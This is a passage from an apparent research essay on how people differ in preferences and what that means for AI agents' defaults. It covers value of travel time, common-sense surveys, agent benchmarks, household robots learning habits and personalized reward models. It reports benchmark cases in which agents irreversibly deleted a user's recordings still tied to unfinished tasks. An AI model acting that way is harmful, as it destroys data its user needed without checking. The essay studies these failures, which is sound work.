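Even attentive people differ in how consistently they choose. In a logit model, erratic choices make all of a person's weights small, and in a mixed logit this may look like a difference in taste. The value of an hour is a ratio of weights, so it stays the same if they all shrink together. One remedy is to let the amount of randomness differ between people. Yu and He (2022), in *Comparing value of travel time and value of travel time saving*, fitted models of this kind, alongside a mixed logit, to the choices of 409 residents of Guangzhou.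 Another remedy is to estimate the value of an hour directly, which *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) compares with the usual approach. Direct estimation also avoids dividing by a price weight close to zero, where a small error can produce an absurdly high value of time.

Estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A bell curve has no lower limit, so if its standard deviation equals its mean, it implies that 16% of travellers would pay to arrive later. A lognormal curve rules this out but has a long upper tail. Researchers can check the assumption by fitting several shapes to the same choices, as *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) does with normal curves, lognormal curves and a flexible model with 2,048 classes. For the Dutch travellers, three classes fitted better than two and four better than three, but Moleman and colleagues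 kept two because they were easier to interpret. Travellers within each group therefore probably still differ.

Records of real purchases avoid the problem of hypothetical choices, but they can also give biased estimates. Fares rise when many people want a flight, so a model that ignores this underestimates how much travellers mind the price and overestimates what they would pay to save time. *Accounting for Price Endogeneity in Airline Itinerary Choice Models* (Lurkin, Garrow and colleagues, 2016) found this bias in data on more than three million tickets. Lyft avoided it by randomising prices. In Prague, Buchholz and colleagues used price differences between drivers, because some habitually bid higher than others and which drivers are nearby is close to random.

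None of these corrections seems likely to remove a difference as large as the one in Prague, where the estimates come from people spending their own money on repeated rides. But they make the exact shape of the spread uncertain, and the share of travellers a default suits is sensitive to that shape.

### Three flights to New York

Suppose an agent finds three flights from the Netherlands to New York that differ only in fare, duration and layover. The table shows each flight's fare plus the monetary value of its extra duration and layover compared with the nonstop flight, using the Dutch estimates. The flight with the lowest total in a group's column is the best one for that group. The last column uses the average of the two groups' values, weighted by group size.

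| Flight | Fare | Time-sensitive | Price-sensitive | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, 8 hours | €900 | €900 | €900 | €900 |
| One stop, 10 hours with a 1-hour layover | €620 | €1,493 | €826 | €1,042 |
| One stop, 14 hours with a 3-hour layover | €500 | €2,507 | €1,063 | €1,530 |

Each flight is better than each of the others in some way. An agent with average weights would book the nonstop flight, which is the best choice for only 32% of travellers. This happens because the time-sensitive minority values its time highly enough to raise the average.

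The result depends on which average the agent uses and on the fares. Moleman and colleagues also fitted an ordinary logit, with one set of weights for the whole sample. With those weights, the drawbacks of the ten-hour flight come to €257, less than the €280 it saves, so an agent using them would book that flight and serve 68% of travellers. If the nonstop flight cost under €206 or over €873 more than the ten-hour one, the two groups would prefer the same flight and either default would serve everyone.

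With only two groups, a default suits either everyone in a group or no one in it. The Prague values are spread more smoothly, with a quarter below $6.80 an hour and a tenth above $21.30. They come from taxi rides, so applying them to flights is only a rough transfer. Suppose travellers with those values choose between a ten-hour journey for $150, a five-hour one for $184 and a three-hour one for $227. An agent that values an hour at $14 would book the five-hour journey, which is the best choice for about 65% of these travellers.

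Knowing why a traveller flies helps the agent only a little. On the New York flights, most people who fly mainly for business prefer the nonstop flight, and most others prefer the ten-hour flight. An agent that booked each group's preferred flight would be right for 63% of the business travellers and 79% of the others, or 75% overall, compared with 68% if it booked the ten-hour flight for everyone.

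The share of travellers who get their best flight does not measure how much the others lose. If the agent books the nonstop flight for everyone, each price-sensitive traveller loses €74. If it books the ten-hour flight for everyone, each time-sensitive traveller loses €593. Averaged over all travellers, the loss is €50 with the nonstop flight and €192 with the ten-hour flight. Two travellers in three would have chosen the ten-hour flight, but booking the nonstop flight for everyone does less harm, even if each euro counts three times as much for the price-sensitive group.

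## Limits that anyone would expect: a survey of common sense and two tests of agents

Travellers on the same route can differ threefold in what they would pay to save an hour, so any default weight will suit some of them badly. Limits look more promising, because it seems obvious that no traveller wants forged papers. But given the false consensus effect that Clark describes, what is obvious to a designer may not be obvious to users. The designer therefore needs evidence of which assumptions people share and whether agents act on them.

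### How far people share common sense

For *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) collected 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as self-evident or at least hoped others would accept. The claims came from volunteers, news articles, political campaign emails, collections of aphorisms and databases of everyday knowledge built for AI ("a ball is round"). In September 2022, each of 2,046 online workers, nearly all in the United States, rated 50 randomly chosen claims, which gave each claim about 23 ratings. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

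The second answer matters because people can share a belief without relying on each other to know it. Whiting and Watts therefore combine two quantities. If *p* is the share of people who agree with a claim, its consensus is

c = 2 × |p − ½|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all answer alike, whether they accept the claim or reject it. Its awareness, *a*, is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The claim's score, which they call its commonsensicality, is

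m = √(c × a)

so a claim needs both to score well. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through an example. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. That gives a consensus of .73, an awareness of .95 and a score of .83. By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus is .14, so its score could not exceed .38 even if everyone had guessed which side was ahead.

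Plain, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. According to *Common sense is not actually very common*, people readily accepted "triangles have three sides" and "avoid close contact with people who are ill" as common sense, but were less willing to accept "perception is the only source of knowledge". But Nguyen and colleagues found that factual claims scored, on average, only 9.4 points out of 100 higher than opinions.

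The same article reports that about 44% of the claims counted as common sense at a cut-off of 75%, and only 6.6% if everyone had to agree. Unanimity is a poor test with so few raters, so the 6.6% is less damning than it sounds. If everybody in the population accepted a claim but one answer in 20 was a slip, 23 raters would all accept it only 31% of the time. A claim that 5% of people sincerely reject would also pass 31% of the time.

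### Agreement on many things at once

Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs people hold in common as a group. A population has what they call *pq* common sense if at least a share *p* of its members give the same answers about at least a share *q* of the claims. Two people match on a claim only if they agree about the claim and about what most others think of it. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones. They then used 50 claims, chosen from across the range of scores, to look for groups of people who matched.

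Liu (2024) reports, in slides on the study titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, that about 8% of people shared the same answers on a quarter of the 50 claims, and almost nobody shared them on half. Even these figures are probably too high, because the statistical model tended to overestimate agreement. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Whiting as concluding that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

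That may well be true of a person's whole set of beliefs, but it doesn't follow that people disagree much about any one of them. Most people hold the popular view on most things and differ from it on at least one. If 82% of people gave the majority's answer on each of 13 claims, about a quarter of the 50, and their answers to different claims were independent, only 8% would side with the majority on all 13.

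An agent on a single errand needs its user to hold only the limits relevant to that errand. Suppose there are four, and 95% of people hold each. If we again assume independence, about 81% of users hold all four. If an agent works for a week and meets 30 such limits, only about 21% of users hold them all. The collective measure therefore matters more for agents with long and varied tasks, even if each default they use is good.

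It would help an agent to know from a user's profile whether the user is likely to disagree with the majority. Age, sex, income and politics had little effect on people's scores, which measure how often they side with the majority. Social perceptiveness, the ability to read other people, had more. But two people with the same score may reject quite different claims. For example, a Democrat and a Republican could get the same score by each rejecting the other party's campaign slogans.

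### Language models take the survey

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions. They scored each model the same way they scored people, by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the human raters. Twenty-five of the models scored below the human median. All 35 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

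The consensus half of the score is also irrelevant to an agent, which has to know what its user takes for granted but doesn't have to believe it. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, lost points for consensus because it disagreed with the claim about showing up. But it correctly predicted that most people would accept the claim, and an agent would use that prediction.

An agent would also benefit from knowing how widely people share an assumption, so that it could act on a near-universal one and be careful with a divisive one. To test whether models capture this, Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" to a claim as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, then calculated the claim's score in that population. The best models' scores had a correlation of .43 with the human scores, while the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-4o was only .13.

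For comparison, two random halves of the human raters correlated .60 with each other. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a baseline and as evidence of how much people differ, but the correlation is also low because each half has only about a dozen raters per claim. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, a model that perfectly predicted the whole population's average opinion would correlate about .87 with the scores from all the raters. The models therefore fall further short than they appear to when compared with .60.

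Several of them, including Claude 3 Opus, also scored most claims close to 0% or 100%. An agent that did this would tend to treat a contested limit as one that either everybody or nobody holds.

### Deleting old documents

An agent that knows people's limits helps them only if it acts on that knowledge. *Implicit Intelligence*, the test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, uses 205 everyday requests to measure whether an agent operating a simulated iPhone does so. A language model simulates the phone, following rules that the agent can't see, such as one that makes newly connected headphones inherit the previous pair's sound settings. The agent starts with the request and a list of apps and actions, and has to find out everything else by looking on the phone.

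Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of a request to "Delete old documents to free up space". An agent that took this literally could sort the files by age and delete the largest old ones. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter read the request as excluding documents that belong to active projects and those without a backup. The agent can check for a backup before it deletes anything, but nothing prompts it to. If it deletes the only copy of a file, the phone reports success, just as it would for a file with a backup. Another model catches the mistake only afterwards, when it compares the agent's actions and the final state of the phone with a list of conditions, all of which the agent must meet to pass.

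On the test's website, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe how three models handled a similar request, to delete old interview recordings. The user's policy requires keeping recordings for 90 days, and four of the six are older than that. Two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked Reminders and deleted only the other two. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both score far higher on the test overall, filtered the files by date and deleted all four.

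The user's personal trade-offs hardly matter in this case. People differ over how long a file must sit untouched before it counts as old, and over how much clutter they will tolerate, but the 90-day policy settles the first question. Looking in Reminders takes a moment, and an interview deleted by mistake may be gone for good, so tidy people and hoarders would both want the agent to look. As with the 40-hour flight, the differences in people's weights don't change the answer.

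The two recordings also show how a shared limit can depend on facts about one person. Everyone wants to keep the files they still need, but those files differ from user to user. The agent can respect this limit without learning anything about the user's tastes, because anyone with those two unfinished tasks would want the same two files kept.

### How the reviewers chose the limits

Language models wrote the first drafts of the scenarios and revised them until one of the leading models failed. That procedure could easily have produced arbitrary traps, so an author edited each draft, and two independent experts then checked that an agent could discover the hidden requirement, that the pass conditions were objective, and that the requirement reflected shared expectations rather than an author's quirks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if the reviewers were unanimous, at least one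 leading model clearly failed it, and at least one passed it in full.

The test therefore covers limits that the reviewers agreed on. Two experts are not many. If 70% of users held a requirement, two users picked at random would both hold it about half the time. The experts were judging what users in general expect, which should have made them stricter than two people reporting their own expectations, but they may still share the assumptions of their own circle. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter say that the scenarios may not represent users of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds.

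In the February 2026 paper, GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open-weight model, did worst, passing 4.9%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the conditions in an average scenario, so many of its failures were partial. On a leaderboard dated March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3%, while the older GPT-5 passed 44.9%.

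These figures show that capable models can miss limits that the reviewers considered fair and discoverable. They don't estimate how often agents cross a user's limits in daily life, because the selection removed every scenario that all the leading models could pass. In most of the 156 partly failed runs that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, the agent could have found the information it needed. Often it had acted without looking around, for instance without opening the calendar. In other runs it switched on a feature but missed a setting that the feature depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

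### From no reminder to an explicit rule

A model that crosses a limit may not know the relevant norm, or may know it but fail to see that it applies. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by giving models progressively more help with the same task. The test has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task, shown from a robot's point of view. In each scene the robot can reach its goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For example, the instruction mentions only a building, and the robot can get there by using the crosswalk or by walking straight across the road.

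GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the robot's actions in every scene three times, first with no reminder about norms, then with a broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, and then with the specific rule. The table gives percentages of all attempts, averaged over the three models. The second to last column shows how often a plan failed mainly because the model missed the norm, and the last shows how often it failed mainly because the model sacrificed the goal to the norm or the norm to the goal.

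| Reminder | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal | Missed the norm | Sacrificed one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| Broad category | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific rule | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

Without a reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts, and in nearly half of all attempts they reached it while breaking the norm. Mentioning the general category raised compliance by 19 points. The models still had to work out the rule themselves, so they must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. In scenes with a private room, compliance rose from 0.7% without a reminder to 71.3% when the models were given the rule.

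But even when given the rule, the models broke it in more than a third of attempts. In some of the other failures, the robot followed the rule but never finished its errand. An agent that has noticed a limit still needs a plan that respects it and completes the task.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro alone. With no help, it followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. Adding a written description of the relevant objects, people and positions, but no norm, raised the figure to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% it reached with the specific rule. Adding five general norms instead, retrieved from a database of 150,000, raised it only to 24.5%. Zhao and colleagues infer that picking out the relevant parts of a scene is harder for the model than knowing the norms.

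The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A person wrote the scene descriptions, and someone who chooses to mention a closed door or a queue has already done part of the noticing for the model. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so their poor result may reflect the database search more than the value of knowing norms. A fairer test of noticing used a small model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to suggest a norm from the picture. With its suggestions, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes, compared with 36.7% when the small model was given only the goal.

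### Missing a limit and disagreeing about it

Suppose an agent deletes a recording attached to an unfinished task. It may never have opened Reminders, it may have read the tasks there without connecting them to the files, or it may have made the connection and decided that freeing space mattered more. In each case the user had a limit, and the agent crossed it by failing to notice or apply it. Only a fourth possibility involves a difference between people, which is that this user wouldn't have minded because she has transcripts and never listens to the recordings again.

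The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent deletes things without looking first, it needs to look more, and information about the user's personality won't help. The agent needs to learn about the user when it looks carefully and still displeases someone unusual.

Low scores on these two tests are evidence of the first problem. They can't show that people want different things, because the pass conditions are the same for every user. They also don't support the context-dependence objection. The *NormAct* results count somewhat against it, since Gemini could usually work out the right behaviour once it had a description of the circumstances. A defender of the objection could fairly reply that a person had to choose which circumstances to describe, and that this choice is the hard part. But agents may learn to make that choice, and the small model trained on pictures already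 has some of this skill.

We also can't use the tests to estimate what share of all implicit limits people agree on. *Implicit Intelligence* leaves out limits its reviewers disagreed on and limits so obvious that every leading model respects them, such as the steak customer's wish not to have his dinner encased in concrete. Counting the rejected drafts wouldn't help much, because language models wrote them to make other models fail, not to represent what people ask for.

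*NormAct* is less clear about whose limits it tests. Most people in many countries would recognise some of its norms, such as crossing at the crosswalk and staying out of private rooms. It also tests giving priority to an elder and washing dishes after use, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms are not culturally universal. In the dishwashing scenes, models given no reminder reached the goal 64.7% of the time but never followed the norm. The models may have failed to notice the dirty dish, but a household that leaves its dishes until the evening would see nothing wrong with the plan.

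### General claims and particular cases

The survey makes common sense look scarce, while *Implicit Intelligence* assumes that users share a good deal of it. Both can be right, because people who disagree about a general claim may still agree about a particular case. One aphorism in the survey recommends telling the truth unless one is an exceptionally good liar. People could disagree about that and still agree that a booking agent shouldn't forge a student card. Each rater has to imagine the circumstances for a general claim, so some of the disagreement may come from people having different cases in mind.

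People can also agree on a general claim but disagree about particular cases. Nearly everyone may accept that people should avoid close contact with anyone who is ill, but a parent with a feverish child is likely to ignore this, and friends may disagree about whether a cough is reason enough to cancel dinner. Similarly, all users want an agent to spare the files they need, but some would say they need all their files.

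So we can't tell from the survey how often people share the limits that matter to an agent. Most of its claims aren't about limits, and raters weren't asked whether they would object to something done on their behalf. A more direct study would show many people the same concrete case, with the six recordings and the two unfinished tasks, and ask whether the agent should have deleted all four old files. Whiting and Watts's second question would be useful there too, because a user who expects everyone to object is the one least likely to mention the limit beforehand. Few people would be likely to approve of the deletion, but opinions would probably differ on the dishes, since some people want a cup washed as soon as it is empty and others are content to leave it in the sink.

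## A household robot that learns one person's habits

A robot told to "prepare an apple" has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it down. Hardly anyone wants an apple on the bathroom floor, but that leaves many other places, and a particular person may want it in only one of them. The robot could ask, but answering three questions about every apple might be as much work as preparing it. It could also do what most people would want, or learn this person's habits from what they have done before.

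*PARAssist* (2026) describes robots that have learned such habits from sources such as typed examples, recorded demonstrations, choices between pairs of driving styles, and observations of a person doing their share of making a pizza.

### Where most people keep things

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simulated robot could tidy a house without instructions by putting things where people usually keep them. The researchers showed 372 online workers an object and a room, and asked them to sort the room's furniture and surfaces into places where the object belongs, places where it might lie before a tidy-up, and places where it would never be. Ten workers judged each combination of object and room, and a place counted as correct if more than half of them said the object belonged there.

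This rule depends on people agreeing enough for a majority to define a tidy house. For about 90% of the data, agreement was only fair to moderate, even after Kant and colleagues kept the eight most consistent of every ten answers. People agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, which have obvious places, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

A robot that knew the majority's answers perfectly would put every object in a correct place, but on average only about 65% of the raters would accept each placement. Raters could accept as many places as they liked, so the other 35% had considered a place the majority approved and left it off their lists. Some were probably careless, but it's unlikely that all were.

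### Rules from a few examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that no single answer suits everyone. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarizes these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies it to clothes that weren't in the examples.

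They tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two examples for every drawer, shelf or other container. The table shows how often the model chose the right container for a new object.

| What the model had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples, summed up in its own rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

The scenarios average 3.5 containers, so guessing would be right about 30% of the time. Relying on common sense did only somewhat better. Writing the rule down helped because the same examples can suggest several rules. Without that step, the model put black socks in the drawer, apparently sorting by type of clothing when the user sorted by colour. A real robot using the method correctly put away 85% of the objects in its tests.

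But the 45.6% doesn't measure how much people differ, because Wu and colleagues wrote the scenarios to cover many ways of sorting. They also asked 40 people whether the robot's placements or a rival method's fitted the examples better, but didn't ask them where they would keep the things themselves.

### Three demonstrations and a vague instruction

A typed example already separates the habit from everything else the person was doing. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings instead. Its benchmark, Preference-based Planning, has 5,000 test groups, each with three recordings of a simulated resident doing chores, a new room, and an instruction that leaves out the resident's preference. The recordings are unlabeled and show more than one habit, so a model also has to work out which habit applies to the new instruction.

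The benchmark covers 290 preferences at three levels. Of these, 75 concern how to carry out an action, such as whether to fill a cup halfway or completely; 135 concern where things go; and 80 concern the order of chores. The main results cover only placement and order, so they leave out choices such as whether to cut the apple.

In one case the resident keeps fruit on the bed. In the recordings, the resident puts oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, a pen and a DVD on a table, and a textbook on a bookshelf. The new room contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3, a small open-weight model, put both the fruit and the pencil on the bed. GPT-4.1 moved only the fruit.

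Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, the model plans its actions directly from the recordings, and the prompt doesn't mention preferences. In the second, it first states the preference it has inferred, such as "wash fruit before eating", and then plans from that statement. In the third, it receives the true preference and only has to plan.

They score each plan by its edit distance from the correct one, which is the smallest number of steps that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If the robot should carry an apple to the fridge and put it in, but carries it to the table and leaves it there, two steps need replacing and the distance is 2. These are the average distances for GPT-5.5, which read the recordings as written logs of actions:

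| Condition | Placement (correct plan averages 15.8 steps) | Order of chores (35.9 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the recordings | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| States the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Receives the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

The models understood the literal instructions. In a separate check, every language model tested carried them out more than 95% of the time.

### Working out the habit or carrying it out

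Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out the preference, not planning around it. The placement results support this well, since giving GPT-5.5 the true preference removes 98% of the error and so leaves little that faulty planning could explain.

The results for order support it less clearly. Giving the model the true preference removes 55% of the error, but the plans still need almost ten edits each. When the model states the preference itself, its plans need 12.48 edits, and knowing the true preference would remove only 2.71 of them. Most of the remaining edits come from the difficulty of planning a long series of chores, which better knowledge of the resident wouldn't fix.

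The benefit of stating the preference is also hard to separate from other changes to the prompt. When the model has to name the preference, the prompt gives it a list of all the possible ones to choose from. The prompt for planning directly has no such list, and neither would a robot in a real home. In a further comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the recordings as video, inferred the preference silently and wrote only the plan. Its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56, nearly as low as the 4.28 it reached by stating the preference. Its order error fell from 24.51 to 15.73 when it inferred the preference silently, and to 12.10 when it stated the preference. Most of the gain therefore comes from thinking about the resident's preference at all, though writing it down helps with longer plans.

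GPT-5.5 names the right placement preference 92% of the time, but some of the statements scored as correct probably lack detail that the planner needs. A statement passes if its keywords and meaning match the true preference. If wrong guesses caused all the extra error compared with using the true preference, each would add about 30 edits, almost twice the length of the plan.

### How far generic assumptions reach

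Xu and colleagues also tested the model without the recordings, so it had to name the preference with no evidence about the resident. GPT-5.5 was still right about placement 82% of the time, compared with 92% with the recordings. Its accuracy on order fell from 78% to 19%. A model can use common sense to guess where eggs might go, but common sense is little help in guessing whether someone cleans before or after cooking.

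The 46% from *TidyBot* weakens the support that the 82% gives to shared defaults. Both figures measure how well a model places household objects when it knows nothing about the person. Part of the gap comes from the models, since Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, and Llama 3 reached only 40% on the newer test. But the habits also differ, and a model can't infer from common sense that this user separates light clothes from dark ones. The researchers in each case decided how many such habits to include, so neither percentage measures how many real people a default would suit.

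### The same habit in another room

Learning a person's habit is more useful if the robot can apply it somewhere new. Xu and colleagues compared tests set in the room used for the recordings with tests set in a different room with different objects. The figures show how often each model named the preference correctly.

| | Placement, same room | Placement, new room | Order, same room | Order, new room |
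|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (written logs) | 95% | 92% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 66% | 63% | 68% | 52% |

They infer that a preference transfers better once it is in words, because a sentence like "fruit goes on the bed" leaves out details such as the wallpaper. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly, because both models had to put the preference into words. One learned it from text and the other from video, and the models themselves were also different. For placement, both lost about three points in the new room, so the advantage of text appears only for order.

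The clothes examples are better evidence that stating a rule helps, because Wu and colleagues kept the model and the examples the same and changed only whether the model wrote the rule down. However, they tested new objects, not a change of room.

The video results also matter to anyone planning to buy such a robot, because a real home doesn't supply written logs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video of the resident, it named only about half of the order preferences in new rooms. In one kind of failure, the video showed the resident washing fruit before cutting it, but the model planned to cut the fruit without washing it first.

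### Assigned habits and real ones

In Preference-based Planning, the researchers drew each preference from their own list and software acted it out, so the data included no real person's habits. The results show that a model can learn a personal habit if one exists and the resident follows it consistently. They don't show how much real households differ, because the researchers would have got the same kind of data even if every home had the same habits.

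The simulated residents are also unusually consistent. Someone who keeps fruit on the bed does so in every house, so none of them is like Ines, whose preferences change with the situation in ways other people's don't. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements from 72 real people, who each organised six sets of objects in the same fridge, pantry or other storage space. When they compared five people's fridges with those of two imaginary users who followed written rules, the real people were less consistent with themselves. A version of the *TidyBot* method put only 44% of objects where the person had put them, and the best method reached 59%. Both used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

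Some of those errors may not have bothered anyone. A person may want all the mugs together without caring which shelf they go on, but the score still counts a different shelf as a mistake. Outside raters tolerated most differences in placement. They objected mainly when an irrelevant object took up an easily reached shelf or a special place such as the vegetable drawer.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked 63 people to arrange the same objects in the same virtual rooms. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was .27, measured as the number of placements they shared divided by the number of different placements they made between them. At that overlap, two people who each placed ten objects would agree on slightly more than four. They would agree on about five in the kitchen and between three and four in the living room. But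 someone who puts a book on the left-hand shelf today may put it on the right-hand one tomorrow, so some of this variation is chance, which makes it hard to measure how far people's preferences differ.

In an older survey, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues asked 1,284 people whether they would keep pairs of groceries on the same shelf (*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, 2015). People could answer "maybe" if they had no firm view, and 29% of the answers were "maybe". Predicting each answer from everybody's average, rounded to "no", "maybe" or "yes", was right 50% of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% with 12 of a person's own answers and a model of which tastes go together. The comparison is a little unfair to defaults, because "yes" and "no" answers can average to "maybe" even for a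 pair on which hardly anyone is undecided. The most common answer for each pair would have been a better default.

### Habits with a trade-off behind them

The same problem is worse when a robot averages positions. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) collected arrangements of a dining table and a desk, among other scenes, and asked eight people to score several automatic versions out of ten. Putting each object at its average position scored 2.3 on those two scenes. On the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate groups, and the midpoint between their cups suits neither. The most typical arrangement, which keeps objects in their usual positions relative to each other, scored 7.4, and a personalised one scored 9.0. Compromise works much worse for habits than it did for the two groups of travellers to Lisbon, so a robot that doesn't know the person should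 choose a common habit instead of averaging several.

The scores also suggest that a wrong guess about a habit often does little harm. All eight people preferred the personalised arrangement to the typical one but still considered the typical one fairly tidy. Someone who finds the fruit on the table can carry it to the bed, and the robot can learn from the correction. Many of the preferences in these tests are similarly arbitrary, unlike a traveller's weights on price and time.

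Some habits do depend on weights. Kapelyukh and Johns mention people who keep fragile glasses away from the edge of a shelf, though this makes them harder to reach. Fashae and colleagues modelled arrangements as a balance between four aims: fitting the layout of the room, keeping often-used things within reach, grouping things that go together, and putting things where other people would expect them. They took each person's weights from a questionnaire. They then chose four people with different patterns of weights, and a planner using each person's weights reproduced between 40% and 90% of that person's placements. By participants' own accounts, they often used common sense to rule out unsafe or unhygienic places and the other aims to choose among the rest.

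A robot needs more than one demonstration to learn such a weight. Suppose a woman keeps her glasses 20 centimetres from the edge of a shelf. The robot can state that distance as a rule and follow it in any kitchen, but on a higher shelf the same 20 centimetres might put the glasses out of her reach. To place them well there, it would need to know how much extra stretching she would accept to avoid a breakage. It could learn that by watching her use shelves of different heights and depths, as researchers learn what an hour is worth to a traveller by varying fares and journey times.

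## Chatbot ratings split into a shared part and a personal part

An agent learns a weight slowly by watching where someone keeps her glasses. Chatbot developers gather choices much faster by showing people several answers to the same question and asking which is best. Thousands of people have made such choices, often dozens each, so researchers can study how much of a rater's preference is shared by everyone and how much is specific to that rater. Papers published since 2025 give conflicting answers.

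### One score for every rater

A reward model is a model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which they will prefer. It reads a question *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score, r(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the logit model from the flight studies with only two options. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so whatever the reward model has learned about raters becomes the chatbot's default behaviour.

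An ordinary reward model ignores who made each choice. If one rater prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, it will give both answers about the same score and satisfy neither rater (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). Varying the answer doesn't solve the problem. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a chatbot that gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% will displease everyone about half the time (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*).

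### Shared directions, personal weights

A separate reward model for each person would need far more choices than most people would ever make. The usual alternative is to score every answer on a few scales that are the same for everyone, and to let raters differ only in how they weight them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Here φ₁ to φ_K are the scales and w_u1 to w_uK are rater *u*'s weights. Researchers call this form low-rank because a few numbers describe each rater. They call the scales directions because each corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers that a language model uses to represent an answer. One direction might run from concise to elaborate and another from informal to formal. The model can learn the directions from all the raters' choices together, so nobody has to choose them in advance. A new rater then adds only *K* unknown weights.

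Some versions of the form allow negative weights, but *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each rater's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. Two raters can then differ in how much they value a direction, but one can't like what the other dislikes unless the model learns a second direction for the opposite taste.

All of them give a rater the same weights for every question. A rater who wants short answers at work and long ones about her health is like Ines, the traveller whose value of time varies from trip to trip in a way particular to her. Unless one of the directions combines length with subject, the model will represent this rater as having no preference about length.

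### Large gains with simulated raters

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, report that personal weights help a good deal in predicting a rater's choices. Their method, PReF, learns the directions from existing raters, then shows a new rater pairs of answers chosen to reveal the most about their weights. After fewer than ten choices, it predicted the new rater's later choices 10–15% better than a single pooled reward model.

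But language models simulated the raters in this comparison. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as a liking for long answers. The other dataset was based on PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries who chatted with 21 language models and scored the answers. PReF needs different people to rate the same answers, but this hardly ever happened in PRISM because participants wrote their own questions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the participants and rate the answers again.

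In another test, PReF used 15 choices from each of 28 volunteers to adapt the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o to that person. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer to the default one 67% of the time. This shows that PReF can improve on the default, but the improvement may not have been personal. If most volunteers wanted more detail than GPT-4o gives, for example, adding detail for everybody would also have beaten the default. To test whether personalization helped, each volunteer would have had to compare answers adapted to them with answers adapted to the whole group.

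Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, which contains real ratings, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. LoRe did this with fewer than four examples per rater.

### Splitting each rater's weights

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measure the personal part separately. They write each rater's weights as

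w_u = w̄ + δ_u

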